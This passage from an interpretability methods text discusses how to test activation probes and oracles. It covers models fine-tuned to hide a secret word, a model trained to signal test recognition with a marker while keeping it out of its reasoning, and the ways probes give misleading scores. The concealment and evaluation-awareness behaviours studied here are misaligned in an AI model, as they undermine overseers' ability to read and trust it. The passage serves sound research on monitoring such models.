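| Hint | 99.7% | 94% | 44% |
| Extraction attempt | 99.9% | 74% | 0% |
| Fixed reply, such as "Okay, got it." | 100% | 68% | 2% |
| Instructed thought | 99.9% | 82% | 20% |
| Unrelated question, such as "What is 15 times 27?" | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |

The probe was almost always right even while the model was multiplying 15 by 27, when it had no reason to represent leaves. The probe was probably identifying the model rather than detecting the word. There is much better evidence that the activations represent the word when a cooperative model gives a hint, because the oracle also finds the word then.

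### Oracles that stop naming the word

The researchers found that training an oracle on activations from a "leaf" model made it worse at finding "leaf". The table shows how often oracles named the correct word when cooperative models gave hints.

| Oracle trained on | Models trained on Taboo data only | Models trained on half ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 78% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 73% |
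| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 66% |

A possible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word. Its training questions were about other things, and a trace of "leaf" present in every activation would not help answer them.

The blind spot is in the oracle, not in the model it reads. The researchers trained another model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". When this model gave hints, the original oracle assigned "leaf" a probability of 0.060 and "moon" 0.320. An oracle trained on a "leaf" model assigned them 0.011 and 0.239, so it lost most of its ability to name "leaf" but much less of its ability to name "moon".

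The word may still be present inside an oracle that fails to name it. A probe on the fine-tuned oracles' own activations identified the hidden word about 93 per cent of the time for hints. However, the probe used an average over the tokens of the oracle's written answer. If an oracle regularly writes "tree" when the word is "leaf", the probe could identify the word from the answer's text. The probe was even more accurate at layer 4, well before layer 18, the only layer where the researchers added the other model's activations.

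A causal test gives stronger evidence. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the correct word by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The oracle therefore had access to information that its fine-tuning had kept out of its output. An investigator who adapts a learned decoder to a particular model should keep the unadapted version as a check.

### A marker for a belief

A secret word is the same in every conversation, but plans and recalled facts vary by prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides labels for evaluation awareness, which also varies by prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning.

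The researchers first invented a company, Guild AI, whose X100 models use the marker in this way. They had GPT-4.1 write 164,470 documents about this fictional world and fine-tuned the model on them. The model learned to use the marker, but it also reasoned openly about whether it was in a test.

To suppress this reasoning, the researchers collected the model's answers to benchmark questions and to real user requests from the WildChat dataset. They kept only benchmark answers with the marker and WildChat answers without it. They then used DeepSeek V4 Pro to remove any reasoning about tests or the marker. They fine-tuned the model on 5,000 edited answers and trained it on 31,644 pairs to prefer edited answers to flawed ones. In half of the pairs, the flawed answer also used the marker wrongly. At test time, they told the model in a system prompt that it belonged to the X100 series, which made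 the behaviour more reliable.

How often the marker appears depends strongly on what the model is told about its situation. It appeared in 14.8 per cent of answers to WildChat requests, 62.1 per cent when the system prompt announced an evaluation, and 0.2 per cent when the prompt said there was none.

But the marker labels only one kind of recognition. The researchers compared it with the original model's reasoning about the same prompts. When that reasoning included a remark that a question looked like a test question, the marker appeared 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 16.5 per cent otherwise. When the reasoning included suspicion that the user was trying to test the model, the marker appeared only 10.6 per cent of the time, compared with 23.7 per cent otherwise. A readout that detects suspicion about the user's motives would therefore score badly against this label.

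### Predicting the marker

The researchers tried to predict the marker from activations recorded before it appeared. They built every readout on the original model, so that none could learn what the marker meant. The table shows AUROCs for four readouts at the last token before the model's reasoning:

- The announced-test probe comes from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator".
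- The spontaneous-remark probe comes from activations just before the original model remarked, without being told, that it was in a test or that a question looked like one.
- The J-lens readout compares words such as "benchmark" with words such as "customer".
- The oracle answers whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment.

| Test set | Announced-test probe | Spontaneous-remark probe | J-lens | Oracle |
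|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user requests) | 0.477 | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with cues that suggest a test) | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with placeholders that suggest a test) | 0.443 | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The BBH scores are weak evidence about whether the model recognises tests, because every BBH prompt starts with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.48 for the announced-test probe, 0.53 for the spontaneous-remark probe, 0.66 for the J-lens and 0.56 for the oracle. On Triggers, all four readouts are close to chance.

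The WildChat result is relevant to prompted training data because the probe built from explicit announcements did no better than guessing, while the one built from spontaneous remarks scored 0.794. But the probe built from spontaneous remarks did not have this advantage on EvalAwareBench or Triggers. Noël's results also suggest that different announcements could have produced a different probe.

Even the better scores may be partly due to chance. The researchers used the same procedure to choose a layer for each of 12 neutral directions. The 95th percentile of these directions' scores had a median of 0.692 across the test sets, higher than the best probe's 0.661. The J-lens and oracle scores in the table are for the best of 22 J-lens versions and the best of 18 oracle versions, which the researchers chose using the test sets themselves. A J-lens word list from earlier work had a median of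 only 0.531. The oracle's underlying model still reached 0.580 without the oracle training when the researchers chose its best version in the same way.

The activations may contain the information despite the low scores. All ten probes in the study came from the original model, and none was trained on the marker to show how high a score was possible. There is also some evidence that the announced-test direction still affects the fine-tuned model. Adding it raised the marker rate on Triggers from 4.8 to 45.7 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. As in Luikham's experiments, a direction that was poor at detecting a state could still change the behaviour associated with that state.

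### Injecting a concept

Concept injection doesn't require any training. Instead, the tester steers the model with a concept's vector while it works on something else:

h′ = h + s × v

Here h is the original activation, v is the concept's vector and s is the strength. The tester knows which concept was added, where and how strongly. Lindsey used this method to test whether Claude models could notice and name a concept that was not in the prompt.

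The method is a poor test of a linear probe at the layer where the tester adds the vector. If the probe's direction is w, its score changes by

w·h′ − w·h = s × (w·v)

For example, suppose the injected vector is v = (3, −1), scaled by s = 2. The injection raises the score of a probe with direction (1, 0) by 6 and doesn't change the score of a probe with direction (1, 3). Both results depend only on the choice of vectors, not on what the model does next. If the probe and the injected vector both come from "Tell me about X" prompts, the probe will almost certainly pass, but that doesn't show whether it would detect an unprompted thought.

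A better test reads the activations several layers after the vector is added, once the model has processed it. The vector should come from a different kind of prompt than the probe's training data. For example, a tester could take the vector for "spider" from two-step questions and train the probe on prompts that instruct the model to think about spiders. The negative examples should receive a vector of the same length for another concept, because otherwise the probe might respond to any disturbance. The vector's strength should also stay within the range the model normally produces, since Che and Li found that stronger vectors can have effects that natural values do not.

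### Traces of narrow training

A state trained into a model may be easier to read than a natural one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models, including six trained to hide a secret word. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens.

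The differences often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words that best matched the difference included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers added the difference to a model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its training data. They also gave these clues to an agent based on GPT-5, which identified specific details of the training over 30 times better than agents that could only chat with the models.

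This is a strong objection to the secret-word results. A model normally represents a planned rhyme or an intermediate fact only when a task calls for it, so the rhyme or fact probably leaves no such trace on unrelated text. A probe could therefore succeed on every secret-word model and still fail to detect the planned rhyme in an ordinary couplet.

The objection is weaker against the marker study, because the state varies within one model. If fine-tuning adds the same vector c to every activation, every probe score changes by w·c, whether or not the marker follows, so the AUROC stays the same. Fine-tuning could still have made the recognition of tests easier for a probe to detect than it naturally is, which would make the weak results even more discouraging.

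One reply to the objection is that better training data can remove most of the trace. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* attributes the trace to overfitting on a theme that all the training examples share. Removing it from the activations made the models worse on their fine-tuning data but better on unrelated data. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly eliminated the trace but sometimes weakened the intended behaviour. The researchers warn that other artefacts may remain.

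Half of the secret-word models were also trained on ordinary data, so they provide a check on this remedy. The researchers applied the logit lens to the average difference between each model's activations and the original model's. The table shows where the secret word ranked among 151,936 tokens for the cooperative models. A random word would rank at about 75,000 on average.

| Word | Hints, Taboo data only | Hints, mixed data | Unrelated questions, Taboo data only | Unrelated questions, mixed data |
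|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaf | 6 | 8 | 734 | 34,700 |
| moon | 6 | 4 | 352 | 20,800 |
| wave | 4 | 5 | 716 | 38,900 |
| flag | 43 | 25 | 3,770 | 37,600 |
| book | 965 | 469 | 47,100 | 38,500 |

For four of the five words, mixing in ordinary data greatly weakened the trace on unrelated questions but left the word just as readable in hints. This is useful to an investigator because the word is now prominent mainly when it is relevant. The oracles' blind spots also shrank with mixed data, so narrow training may have caused much of that problem too.

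Training on mixed data did not remove every difference between the models. The probes' 99.2 per cent accuracy on unrelated questions includes the models trained this way, so a supervised probe can still identify a model when the logit lens no longer reveals its word.

### A fairer test for planning

These results suggest that the hidden state should vary within each model and that the fine-tuning data should include plenty of ordinary text. They also suggest comparing the fine-tuned and original models on random text before testing a probe, to see whether fine-tuning left a trace, and then testing the probe on models not used to train it. A second probe, trained on the known labels, would provide the upper bound on performance that the marker study lacks.

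Training a different plan into each of two models could also solve a problem with the couplet test, which is that one model can't supply two plans for the same first line. The investigator would take first lines that rhyme with both "fight" and "light". They would fine-tune model A to end the couplet with "fight" for a random half of these lines and with "light" for the rest, and fine-tune model B to do the reverse.

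| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the lines | fight | light |
| Second half of the lines | light | fight |

Someone who knew only the first line, or only the model, would have a 50 per cent chance of guessing the word. The word depends on the combination of the two, so a linear probe could not succeed just by adding up separate cues for each. If a probe trained on instructed thought in the original model could tell the "fight" cases from the "light" cases, it would be detecting something much closer to the planned word than either cue.

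The fine-tuned models might learn to choose the word only at the end of the line, so the investigator would need the causal swap at the line break. A rhyme learned this way may also work differently from one that a model chooses without that training, so a successful probe would still have to pass the test on ordinary couplets.

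## Correcting scores for wrong labels and shortcuts

Some proxy labels for planning and recall are wrong. For example, a model may be labelled as having planned "fight" when it wrote the word without planning it. Such errors usually make a probe's score too low, by an amount the investigator can calculate. But if the probe and the labels depend on the same misleading cue, the score can be too high, and the usual correction raises it further.

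### Errors unrelated to the probe

Suppose a share a of the items labelled positive are truly negative, and a share b of those labelled negative are truly positive. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved a result equivalent to

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If a probe's true AUROC is 0.95, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, its observed AUROC is 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.815.

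The formula follows from the definition of AUROC, which compares a random item labelled positive with a random item labelled negative. With these error rates, there are four kinds of pair:

| Which labels are right | Share of pairs | Chance that the item labelled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Only the positive one | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| Only the negative one | 0.08 | 0.5 |
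| Neither | 0.02 | 0.05 |

When only one label is right, both items belong to the same true class, so each is equally likely to score higher. The average over all pairs is 0.815.

An investigator who knows a and b can recover the true gain over 0.5 by dividing the observed gain by (1 − a − b). Balanced accuracy follows the same formula. Wrong test labels therefore shrink a transfer score and its ceiling by the same factor, which cancels out of retention once chance is subtracted from both, so Luikham's figure of 0.906 for instructed deception probes needs no correction for these errors. The errors also don't change which of two probes is better on the same test set, but it takes more data to see the difference.

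Wrong labels can distort detection and false-alarm rates more. With the same label errors, a probe that detects 90 per cent of actual positives and flags 5 per cent of actual negatives would appear to detect 81.5 per cent of positives and flag 22 per cent of negatives. Most of those apparent false alarms are positives mislabelled as negatives. Menon and colleagues also give equations for recovering the true rates from the observed ones.

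Estimating a and b is difficult because they are shares of the labelled groups, so they depend on how common the concept is as well as on the labeller's error rates. Suppose a judge mislabels 5 per cent of true positives and 5 per cent of true negatives. If half the items are positive, a true AUROC of 0.95 is measured as 0.905. If only 1 per cent are positive, about 84 per cent of the items the judge labels positive are mistakes, and the same probe's measured AUROC is 0.57. The investigator should therefore check a sample of items with each label instead of relying on the judge's overall accuracy.

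Menon and colleagues note that the wrongly labelled data do not determine a and b without further assumptions. For planning and recall, a human check doesn't help much, but a causal test gives a rough guide. If swapping "fight" for "light" at the line break fails to change the ending in 30 per cent of the lines labelled "fight", then a might be as high as 0.3. It could be much lower, because a swap can fail even when the model has a plan.

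### When the label and the probe share a cue

The formula assumes that mislabelled items score like the other members of their true class. This is often false. Suppose a judge recognises only blatant lies, and a probe responds only to blatant wording:

| Answers | Number | Judge's label | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant lies | 50 | Lie | 1 |
| Subtle lies | 50 | Honest | 0 |
| Honest answers | 100 | Honest | 0 |

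The probe has an AUROC of 1 against the judge's labels. Its true AUROC is 0.75, because it ranks half the lies correctly and ties the other half with the honest answers. A third of the items labelled honest are lies, so b is 1/3, while a is 0. If the label errors had been unrelated to the probe's scores, the observed AUROC would have been 0.67.

Applying the correction to the observed score of 1 gives 1.25, which is impossible. When label errors are unrelated to the probe, the observed AUROC cannot exceed 1 − (a + b)/2, which is 0.83 in this example. A higher score means that the estimates of a and b are wrong or that the probe makes some of the same mistakes as the labeller. A shared cue may still have inflated a score below the limit. With the same labels, the correction would turn an observed 0.80 into 0.95 whether or not this had happened.

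In Luikham's hand check, the judge and a human disagreed on fabrication in 15 per cent of the answers. If 15 per cent of the labels were wrong in a test set with equal numbers of lies and honest answers, a probe that classified every answer correctly would have a balanced accuracy of only 0.85. But the probe trained on spontaneous lies reached 0.934. The labels may have been better than the hand check suggests, or the probe may have learned to reproduce some of the judge's errors. The comparison is rough because the hand check covered only fabrication, while the probe's labels also covered omission.

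Rhyme labels can have the same problem, since a probe that responds to the cue "soldier" will often agree with the label "fight" even on lines where the model had no plan. The investigator needs some labels from a source that doesn't depend on the cue, such as a causal test on each line, because more labels of the same kind would not help.

### Rare states

A probe with an accurate AUROC can still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 responses contain the state it looks for, and that it catches 90 per cent of these and flags 5 per cent of the rest. It correctly flags 90 responses and wrongly flags 495, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, are right. This share is the probe's precision:

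precision = p × D / (p × D + (1 − p) × F)

Here p is the prevalence of the state, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. In a test set where half the responses contain the state, the same probe would have a precision of 95 per cent. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, so it would be the same in both cases. At 1 per cent prevalence, half the alarms would be correct only if the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.9 per cent and the detection rate didn't fall. A probe for one particular idea, such as "spider", has this problem on nearly all ordinary text.

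The false-alarm rate also depends on the negative examples. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested probes for harmful requests on benign prompts that sound harmful, and the probes flagged between 29 and 42 per cent of them. At a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent, the precision in the example above would be about 3 per cent. A "spider" probe therefore needs negative examples that mention insects, webs and legs, as well as unrelated prose.

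### Random labels and selectivity

A flexible probe may learn a task from its training examples instead of finding the answer in the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

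Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger network is much better at memorising. Its 0.1-point advantage over the linear probe is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech in a nonlinear form. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

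A control task is most useful when it preserves the suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied activations from a model's written reasoning into a run where it had to answer immediately. They trained probes to predict which activations would produce the right answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.836. But activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so the probes might only have detected position in the reasoning.

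To check whether position explained the probes' score, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and retrained the probes. This left each position's success rate unchanged, but the AUROC fell to 0.552, so position explains little of the original score. They also kept all the activations from each question in the same data split, because a probe could otherwise recognise a question from its training set.

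The same idea would suit the couplet test. The investigator could shuffle the final-word labels among couplets that need the same rhyme sound, then train a second probe on the shuffled labels. If the original probe detects only the sound, the second should do about as well.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the paper points out that a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method ranked as the least selective probe, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to investigate a probe, but subtracting the control score does not give the probe's true accuracy.

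Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compress activations into a small set of codes instead of training supervised probes. They then measure the mutual information between the codes for a prompt and those for the later output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This removes the risk that a probe memorises its labels, but shortcuts in the text can still affect the result. The method gives averages over many prompts, so it can't show whether the model planned a particular line.

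### A classifier that sees only the text

A text-only classifier shows how much of a probe's score the wording could explain. It usually uses word counts and gives more weight to words that appear in few texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if the probe beats both this classifier and a baseline that always predicts the most common label.

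Probes sometimes do only slightly better than classifiers that see just the text. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a text-only classifier detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.84 to 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B. The probes scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher on Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 higher on Llama. By contrast, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a classifier based on word statistics did much worse than the probe.

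A probe's margin over a text-only classifier also depends on the test set. Tsatsos trained probes on prompts from XSTest, which uses the same alarming words in harmless and harmful requests, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on held-out XSTest prompts, but by 0.03 to 0.20 on prompts from other sources. Testing on a single set can therefore overstate how much a probe detects beyond the wording.

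Word counts are a weak baseline for a probe because they ignore most of a sentence's structure. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses four baselines, including one based on short sequences of characters and another on the model's input embeddings, before any layer processes them. A second language model given the same text, as suggested earlier for checking decoders, would be a stricter baseline. If a probe and a text-only classifier score the same, the probe doesn't necessarily rely on wording, since the two may reach the same answers in different ways.

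*Why2Speak* (2026) examines whether probes can predict a model's decision to intervene. The probes beat a text-only classifier by a modest amount before the model reasoned and by much more afterwards. The high early scores were therefore poor evidence that the model had already decided.

### Random directions

Searching for the best layer raises the score that a useless probe can get. With 200 positives and 200 negatives, the AUROC of a useless direction typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.03. Across 30 independent layers, the largest difference would average about 0.07, which gives the useless probe an AUROC of about 0.57 if the investigator may also reverse the direction's sign.

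Neighbouring layers of a model are not independent, so the search has fewer than 30 independent chances to find a high score. Noël allowed for this by giving his random directions a correlation of 0.89 between neighbouring layers. An investigator can run the same search on a few hundred such directions and use the 95th percentile of their scores as the threshold. Content-free directions, trained on the same examples with scrambled labels, are a useful second control because they also reflect any quirks in those examples.

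Another remedy is to choose the layer without using the test data. *Why2Speak* does this with nested cross-validation, which selects the layer within each training portion and scores the probe on the portion left out. This removes the inflation, but the layer that scores best on prompted examples may still not be the one that transfers, as with Luikham's instructed probe.

### Changing the state but not the task

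A probe that beats these baselines may still be detecting a topic that usually accompanies the state, rather than the state itself. Investigators can test for this by keeping the task text the same and changing the context in a way that should change the model's state. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports such a test for preferences.

The researchers repeatedly gave Gemma 3 27B two tasks and let it choose one. From these choices they estimated a utility for each task, such that

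probability of choosing A over B = Φ(utility of A − utility of B)

where Φ is the bell-curve function used earlier for AUROC. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from activations recorded while the model processed each task on its own. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the utilities of new tasks, and of 0.82 for topics absent from training. Predictions from a separate model's text embeddings reached only 0.35 on such topics.

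The probe might still have been detecting mathematics, having learned that Gemma likes it. So the researchers added system prompts that changed what the model preferred, such as "You hate cheese", and measured its choices again. The new utilities correlated at only 0.11 with the old ones. The original probe, applied to the new activations, predicted the new utilities with a correlation of 0.63. A probe that detected fixed properties of the tasks would have failed to do this.

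This result rules out a probe that responds only to the task, but the system prompt states the preference. A text-only classifier that received both the prompt and the task might therefore use "You hate cheese" to predict the model's choices on cheese tasks. The researchers made the test harder by pairing prompts such as "love cheese, hate maths" and "love maths, hate cheese". Both prompts mention both subjects, so the mention of a subject alone can't explain the difference. On the tasks that these prompts targeted, changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.88 with changes in the model's choices.

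Results were mixed for characters whose descriptions mostly implied their preferences. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.74 with the choices of a practical Midwesterner, 0.38 with those of a villain and −0.16 with those of a sadist who preferred harmful requests. A probe trained on the villain reached 0.68 on the sadist, so the activations did contain information about the sadist's preferences. The default probe may have learned something close to "acceptable to the assistant", which matches preference for most characters but not for one who enjoys cruelty. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a later paper on the work, reports that its preference direction does follow the changed preferences of an evil persona.

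Steering provided some causal evidence. In pairs where the model had no strong preference, adding the probe's direction to one task and subtracting it from the other changed the probability of a choice by about 17 percentage points. Random directions changed it by an average of −0.8 points, which suggests that the effect depended on the direction used.

A similar test would work for recall. The prompt could state that Ana drew either the animal that spins webs or the animal that makes honey, then ask in identical words how many legs her animal has. A probe that responds only to the wording of the question would give the same score in both cases. Attention might still carry the word "webs" forward, so the prompt should describe the spider in ways absent from the probe's training data. For planning, comparing the two models trained to end the same first lines differently is a stricter test,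 because none of the text changes.

### Diagnosing a suspicious score

Several biases can affect the same score, so a probe that passes one of these tests may still fail another.

| Symptom | Likely bias | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even a probe trained in the target setting scores modestly | Wrong labels | Check a sample of items with each label | Correct the score or remove doubtful items |
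| The score is higher than the label errors should allow | A cue shared by label and probe | Score obvious and subtle cases separately | Get labels from a source that doesn't use the cue |
| AUROC is high but most alarms are wrong | Rarity | Calculate precision at the expected prevalence | Raise the threshold or confirm alarms another way |
| The probe also learns random labels | Memorisation | Run a control task | Use a simpler probe and keep related items together when splitting the data |
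| A text-only classifier does as well | Revealing wording | Test on positives and negatives with matched wording | Rebuild the training and test sets |
| Random or content-free directions score well | Layer search or test format | Score them with the same procedure | Fix the layer in advance and match the formats |
| The score doesn't follow a change in the model's state | Topic detection | Put the same task in different contexts | Train on examples from several contexts |
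| The probe ranks items well but flags almost none | Threshold shift | Compare the scores of known negatives in both settings | Reset the threshold on negatives from the target setting |
| The score rises when a prompt merely names the word | Priming by mention | Test on prompts that mention the word without an instruction | Name every candidate word in every training prompt |
| A decoder gives plausible answers that are hard to verify | Guessing from the text | Ask a language model that has only the text | Test on cases with unexpected answers |
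| The probe detects a concept, but swapping it doesn't change the output | Information present but unused | Repeat the swap at other tokens and layers | Claim only that the information is present |
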